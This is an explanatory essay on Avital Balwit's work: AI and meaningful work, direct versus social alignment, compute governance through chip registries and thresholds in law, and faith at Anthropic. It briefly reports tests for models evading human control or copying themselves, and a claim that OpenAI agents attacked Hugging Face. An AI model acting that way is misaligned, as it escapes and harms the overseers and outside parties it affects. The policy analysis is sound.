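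Balwit acknowledges that feeling useless could be a problem even in a rich society. She discusses the Culture, the civilisation in Iain Banks's science-fiction novels, whose citizens have everything they want except a sense of being useful, which they get by intervening in less advanced civilisations. She asks what people would do if machines were better at that too. She answers that AI capable of replacing people should, if aligned, be able to help them find meaning. She concedes that this may sound self-serving or wishful.

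AI could help someone learn the piano or find a local choir that needs a tenor. Helping people feel needed seems harder, because the more AI can do, the fewer tasks people need each other for.

*What Will We Do?*, an essay published on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises a different objection, that people have to learn to enjoy serious leisure, mostly when young, and that free time won't teach them. More than half of American adults do something artistic, but only 2% organise their lives around it. The share who had read a book for pleasure in the past year fell from 61% in 1992 to 48.5% in 2022. According to the essay, attitudes formed by late adolescence explain a third of the variation in how much people read forty years later. The adults AI will displace are therefore "already formed", and schools are cutting the subjects that might prepare their children.

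The author runs an organisation that teaches through Socratic dialogue, and admits a stake in the argument. The figures mostly describe people who had jobs or other demands on their time, so they are weak evidence of what the same people would do with whole days to fill. If adolescence explains a third of the variation in reading, something else explains the other two-thirds. The standard may also be too high, since the volunteers in the free-time experiments only had to imagine seeing friends or exercising. But the author is persuasive about institutions such as choirs, sports leagues and volunteer fire departments, where other people notice if a member doesn't turn up, and which adults can join too.

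### The essay with Tyler Cowen

Balwit returned to these questions in May 2025 with "AI Will Change What It Is to Be Human. Are We Ready?", an essay she wrote with the economist Tyler Cowen for the online publication The Free Press. The Palladium essay was about people who had lost their jobs, and this one also covers people who still have them. Balwit and Cowen expect AI to bring great benefits, but they think people will have to work out how to live meaningful lives when humans are no longer the most intelligent beings around.

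Balwit uses herself as an example in an extract that Cowen posted on his blog, Marginal Revolution, in *How will AI change what it means to be human?* (2025). She looks back on her old writing speed and calls her former self "Claude pre-Claude". She still thought she wrote better than the models, but they were far faster and she expected them to become better writers than she was. When she used Claude at work, she was impressed and humbled by how easily it did what used to make her "feel uniquely valuable".

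This is a problem for the argument she had made a year earlier. She felt the loss even though she had a salary, a prestigious job and plenty to do, and nobody could have blamed her for being slower than a computer. Her feeling resembles a much milder form of the uselessness that Farre and colleagues found in Spain, and a basic income would not relieve it.

Cowen advises facing the question early. He had tenure and, at 63, was not worried about his own future, but he wrote that he asked himself every day how he would stay relevant. He thought too few people did the same, and he called dismissing AI because it makes things up the "fool's trap of 2025".

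In *Today at 4 p.m*, Bari Weiss (2025), the founder of The Free Press, announced a livestream with the two authors for 13 May, the day after the essay came out. She called it the most important essay on AI that the publication had ever run. The 45-minute conversation was for subscribers. According to The Free Press' *How to Prepare for the AI Takeover*, it covered whether people were helping to build the tools that would make them obsolete, what AI would mean for human flourishing, and how to adapt in practice to machines much smarter than people.

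Lee Rainie, who directs the Imagining the Digital Future Center, replied that week in *The mixed impact AI systems will have on the essence of being human* (Rainie, 2025). He wrote that his centre had asked scores of experts similar questions for its report "Being Human in 2035", and that they disagreed about how far the changes would be for the worse.

In a piece for the Hudson Institute, Aaron MacLean took issue with another of Cowen's remarks, that he was using the time AI saved him to read Trollope and think about his next column. MacLean worries that people who let AI digest information and write for them lose the mental discipline that comes from taking notes, memorising things and organising their own thoughts. Cowen had decades of that discipline before he had any AI, which may be why he enjoys reading Trollope. A student who has always had AI to summarise novels may find them much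 harder to enjoy.

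## Who should set AI's goals and limits

When a shop replaces its copywriter with an AI model, the model may do exactly what the owner wants while the copywriter loses her income. Balwit and the Virginia economist Anton Korinek wrote about this kind of conflict in *Aligned with Whom?* (2022), two years before her essay on the end of work. They point out that people who want AI to share "our" goals often fail to say whose goals they mean.

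They therefore distinguish two kinds of alignment. Direct alignment means that an AI system pursues the goals of its operator, the person or organisation running it, regardless of the effects on anyone else. Social alignment means that it pursues goals consistent with those of society and takes account of everybody it affects.

The two differ because of externalities, which are effects on people who did not agree to them and are not compensated for them. Pollution is the textbook case. Korinek and Balwit's examples from AI include surveillance, unfair loan decisions, and lower wages when AI displaces workers. Externalities can also be good. For example, a tool for scientific discovery may benefit the world far more than it benefits its developer.

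In one of their examples, a man called Mark builds a recommendation system that maximises engagement with a social network. It makes politics much more polarised, but Mark carries on after finding out. Direct alignment has succeeded because the system has done what he asked, but social alignment has failed. In another version, Mark is dismayed because he cares about polarisation and had left it out of the system's goal, so direct alignment has failed.

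The software and the damage are the same in both versions, but the remedies are different. Better engineering would help the dismayed Mark, but the indifferent Mark already has what he wants, and better engineering might only get him more of it.

To use invented figures, suppose Mark's present system earns him $10 million a year and does $15 million of harm to other people, while a calmer one would earn him $8 million and do $2 million of harm. Mark prefers the first, even though, counting everyone, it leaves society $5 million worse off and the second would leave it $6 million better off. He would switch if he had to pay a tax equal to the harm. The calmer system still does some harm, which Korinek and Balwit accept because they want operators to weigh externalities, not necessarily eliminate them.

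### What society wants

It is hard to put a figure on the harm and to decide how to weigh one person's loss against another's gain. Economists use a social welfare function, a formula that combines everyone's wellbeing into a single score. A utilitarian function adds up each person's wellbeing, W = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ. A Rawlsian one, named after the philosopher John Rawls, counts only the wellbeing of the worst-off person, W = min(u₁, …, uₙ). If an AI system raises two people's wellbeing from 5 to 9 and lowers a third's from 5 to 3, the utilitarian score rises from 15 to 21, which favors using the system, but the Rawlsian score falls from 5 to 3, which favors not using it.

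Voting does not reliably settle such disagreements either. If one person ranks three policies A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B, then majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so no policy beats both of the others. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in the 1950s that, given a few reasonable conditions, no method of combining people's rankings always produces a consistent group ranking unless one person dictates the result.

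Korinek and Balwit settle for a partial ordering. If nearly everyone prefers A to both B and C but people disagree about B and C, a socially aligned system must not choose B or C when it could choose A. Society has given it no instruction for choosing between B and C. People are sometimes happy to leave such choices to the operator, as with the design of a new product. When they aren't, governments have to find a way to settle the dispute.

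This is a sensible retreat, but it leaves out most of what people argue about. Almost everybody wants AI to save lives, but B and C disagree about how many jobs a country should give up for cheaper goods. Korinek and Balwit expect agreement to shrink as the group grows, though they suggest that nearly all of humanity might agree that nobody should build AI that displaces all human labour without ensuring people have enough to live on. Balwit's 2024 essay assumes that people already have enough.

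Korinek and Balwit's first remedy is to assess what harm a system does, much as governments require environmental assessments before an airport is built. Employees and customers can then put pressure on a company, but such pressure works better on individuals than on large organisations, so laws are needed too. Governments could ban the worst uses, set minimum standards, let injured people sue, or tax the harm. They would consider taxing excessive automation and giving the money to workers who lose their jobs, but not banning automation.

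They also want some rules to apply directly to AI systems, whoever operates them. A rule that lending software must be unbiased would restrain dishonest banks and might catch honest mistakes. It may also be easier to enforce than a rule for loan officers, because an inspector can test the software on thousands of applications.

In the paper, Korinek and Balwit expected AI to be poor at resolving ambiguity. In their example, a phone assistant is told late at night to "call Jon" and wakes its owner's boss instead of reaching his brother Jonathan. This part of the paper has dated, because today's models are much better at guessing what their users mean. That improvement helps users but not the people outside the conversation, so the case for social alignment is stronger than it was in 2022.

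### Regulating AI through its chips

In her 2023 Asterisk article *How We Can Regulate AI*, Balwit proposes compute governance as a way to check whether developers follow rules. This means overseeing AI development through the chips and computing power it needs. She wrote the article in a personal capacity while working at Anthropic.

People can copy and hide the data and algorithms behind a model, but chips are physical objects, and training a leading model takes huge numbers of them. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the computing power used for leading systems grew 350-million-fold in 13 years. When Balwit wrote, the best chips cost $10,000 to $40,000 each, and fewer than two dozen factories worldwide could make them. Manufacturers already gave each chip a unique number that was fairly hard to remove.

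Her scheme starts with a registry of each chip's number and owner, updated by the owner whenever a chip is sold, damaged or retired. Governments already keep similar records of cars and nuclear material. But the registry would not show whether a company with 20,000 chips was training one large model or running a hundred small projects. So anyone with a large number of chips would also have to register big training runs in advance. The developer would describe the model and its safety measures, report how the previous version did in tests, and list the tests planned for the new one. The data centre, which usually belongs to another company, could file its own report as a check.

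A developer could still lie, so Balwit describes a way to detect this, proposed by Yonadav Shavit, then a doctoral researcher at Harvard. The chips would occasionally save snapshots of their computations. An algorithm would hide the most sensitive details before the regulator compared the snapshots with the registered plan. She admits that parts of this are unsolved research problems and that the method might leak trade secrets. She thought governments could immediately take the simpler step of making data centres report very large runs and verify their customers' identities, as banks do.

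The regulator would also need standards for the models themselves. Balwit favours tests of whether a model could cause real harm, for example by helping terrorists build weapons or by evading human control. In an early test, ARC Evals, a project of the non-profit Alignment Research Center, examined whether a model could copy itself and acquire resources. Another possible standard would limit how much larger each new model could be than the last one verified as safe, so that surprising abilities would appear in smaller steps.

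A developer that broke the rules could face fines or criminal penalties, lose its chips, or have to stop a training run midway. Balwit says enforcement would have to happen within weeks or months, because models develop so quickly. She acknowledges that the tests were at an early stage. That is a serious weakness, because a regulator would need them to decide which training runs to stop.

### Ways round the rules

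Developers might avoid large data centres by spreading a training run over many ordinary computers. Balwit estimates that training GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, would take about 10,000 MacBook Pros a month. The laptops would cost $24 million, while the original training probably cost $4–12 million. With 600,000 borrowed laptops, training might take one night. She says this approach was not feasible when she wrote, because chips that are far apart exchange updates too slowly, and she expects it to remain inefficient. She thinks that if it did become practical, intelligence agencies could probably detect an operation involving so many people or so much hardware.

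Companies might also move to countries with looser rules. Balwit replies that American firms design nearly all the advanced chips, and that the Netherlands, which supplies the machines, and Taiwan, which does the manufacturing, would almost certainly cooperate with the United States. Export controls could keep chips out of countries that refused to enforce the rules. She would prefer light rules for a few very large projects, and other governments might agree to enforce those rules themselves.

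This reply holds only if Washington wants to use its power this way. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, a much stronger chip than earlier rules had allowed, to approved customers in China. That month American prosecutors described a smuggling network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. The smuggling supports the case for a registry, because export controls alone do not show where a chip goes after its first sale.

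Another worry is that regulation would protect the largest companies, including Balwit's employer. She answers that the rules would spare small academic projects and start-ups. They might cover very few developers. In 80,000 Hours' *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, Heim, a researcher she cites, estimates that fewer than 100 organisations, and probably fewer than 30, were ordering more than 1,000 chips for a couple of months.

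That reassures a start-up that builds on someone else's model more than one that wants to compete with Anthropic. If complying cost $5 million, it would add 0.5% to the cost of a $1 billion training run and 25% to the cost of a $20 million one. Whether this matters depends on where governments set the threshold.

### What became law

Several governments have since used computing thresholds, which count the arithmetic operations needed to train a model.

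| Rule | Threshold in operations | Main duties for developers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Tell the government about training plans and safety tests | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10²⁵ | Notify the European Commission, test for serious risks, secure the model, report incidents | Duties began in August 2025 |
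| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10²⁶ | Publish safety information and report critical incidents | Took effect in January 2026 |

The American order came closest to Balwit's proposal, because it covered training runs that developers were still planning and made owners of very large computing clusters report the clusters' location and computing power. It lasted less than fifteen months. The EU's law requires developers to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which can be before training ends. It also provides for fines and lets the Commission have a model withdrawn from the market. California's law has penalties too, but it relies mainly on making companies publish what they do.

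None of these rules creates a registry that tracks chips from owner to owner. A global registry was still only a policy option in a report described in February 2024 by the Bennett School (2024), Cambridge's public policy school. Export controls on chips predate Balwit's essay, but governments have used them mainly to limit what China can buy, and they don't require safety tests.

The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *What Role Can Compute Play in AI Governance* calls computing power a useful proxy for deciding which systems need extra testing beforehand. This proxy can become outdated, however, probably most of all because of more efficient algorithms. The number of operations needed to train a language model is roughly six times its active parameters (the adjustable numbers it uses for each fragment of text) times the number of fragments in its training data. The Chinese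 company DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion fragments for its V3 model of December 2024. That gives 6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³), or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. V3 was close to the best American models of the time on many tests but used only a third of the EU's threshold.

The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as risky, and regulators can lower thresholds over time, but each reduction covers more developers and makes the light regime more burdensome. Balwit's essay does not address this objection. Her suggested limit on the growth of models has the same weakness, because a model can become more capable without becoming larger.

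In a discussion of *OHGOOD*, a proposal for an organisation that would run a chip register, one participant doubts that a single algorithmic trick will let developers leap ahead. But the participant worries about fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a finished model. Someone could fine-tune a published model for a dangerous purpose with far fewer chips than it took to build. Compute governance would help mainly by stopping the original company from publishing the model.

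### Choosing a model's values

Chip rules can limit what companies build, but the companies still decide most of how their models behave. Anthropic publishes and trains Claude with a long document, which it calls a constitution, describing the values it wants Claude to have. In May 2026 Balwit wrote for The Free Press about being part of an organisation that makes such choices. TaxProf Blog published long extracts under her title, *Searching for God in Silicon Valley* (2026).

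The essay begins with a running joke at San Francisco parties that AI researchers are "building God". Balwit disagrees with outsiders who take the joke as a sign that clever people who have lost their religion are making an idol to replace it. She has met nobody who means the joke literally, and she thinks people have always found meaning in intense work. In her view, AI is unusual because the work keeps raising questions about what people are and what comes after them.

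Balwit is agnostic, but she attends churches and synagogues and prays. She says she takes the responsibility of her work seriously but still wishes she had "clearer moral guidance". Religion appeals to her partly because it has long combined an account of the world with guidance on how to live. She also thinks it may be true, and says she wouldn't be searching if she saw it only as a tool.

Balwit's warning about overconfidence comes from the Christian idea of pride, the belief that one's own judgement deserves more trust than other people's or God's. She writes that this work requires some confidence, but that too much could be "quite literally, catastrophic". She is relieved that many of the colleagues she most admires are uneasy about being wrong, though she finds fewer reminders to be humble outside religion.

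The essay seems to have drawn little published argument, but at least one other account of Silicon Valley conflicts with Balwit's impression. New Savanna (2026), a blog, quotes Rayan Krishnan, who runs the AI testing company Vals AI, as saying that people talk matter-of-factly and without irony about building a "machine God". Balwit and Krishnan are each describing the people they happen to meet. Those people may also mean a machine with godlike powers rather than a supernatural being, which would make the two accounts easier to reconcile.

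The humanist chaplain Greg Epstein argues more broadly, in *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, that the technology world has acquired its own deities, moral codes and threats of damnation. Balwit partly agrees. According to Buteau's summary of her essay, she sees an expectation of sweeping change in AI culture and thinks a mostly materialist community has unintentionally taken on some features of faith. She disagrees about the motive, which is hard for outsiders to establish, and perhaps for insiders too.

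Anthropic has also looked for guidance from religious people. In Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI*, the technology ethicist Brian Green says the company seemed to realise that its power was "outstripping their in-house wisdom". Mr Cootsona, who directs the organisation AI and Faith, remembers Anthropic's staff saying that the questions had become too big for them.

Asking for advice is better than not asking, but Balwit's paper with Korinek suggests a limit to how much it can help. Religious traditions agree that murder is wrong and disagree about assisted dying, so their advice is likely to be clearest where society already agrees. Someone at Anthropic still has to choose which advisers to listen to. Korinek and Balwit considered a well-meaning person who runs an AI system for everyone's benefit but misjudges what everyone wants, and concluded that "the supposed altruist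 would become a dictator". They thought the risk was significant wherever no democratic process could correct the mistake. Humility makes such mistakes less likely but doesn't let anyone outside the company correct them.

### Building what one fears

The main criticism of Balwit's position is that people who believe AI could be catastrophic should not help build it. A talented person who joins a leading AI company makes that company more capable, and its competitors have to move faster to keep up.

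In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport argues that today's AI companies have no idea how to build a superintelligent machine, but that people who think humanity's fate depends on winning a race will "care less about the damage" they do on the way. His example is a set of OpenAI experiments in the summer of 2026. He says OpenAI gave AI agents dangerous features and too little containment to get a better score on a hacking test, and that this led to attacks on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. He concedes that OpenAI may also have wanted a good result before a stock market listing. The case is weak evidence about Anthropic. Newport's confidence that superintelligence is far away also looks hard to justify after the progress of 2026, though his argument about carelessness does not depend on how far away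 it is.

Balwit's best reply is still the argument she made in 2021, before she joined Anthropic, that it is better for people who cannot stop the technology to steer it. In the 2026 essay she writes that she has "small but real leverage over how this goes". On a separate question, she denies that her search for God is in tension with her work.

The 2021 reply is stronger against the idea that one person's refusal would stop AI than against the charge of speeding AI up, since an inevitable technology can still arrive before anyone has made it safe. Judging whether insiders' influence is worth the extra speed requires knowing which decisions they changed. Outsiders can rarely tell, because a model that a safety team held back for three months looks much the same to them as one that was three months late for other reasons.
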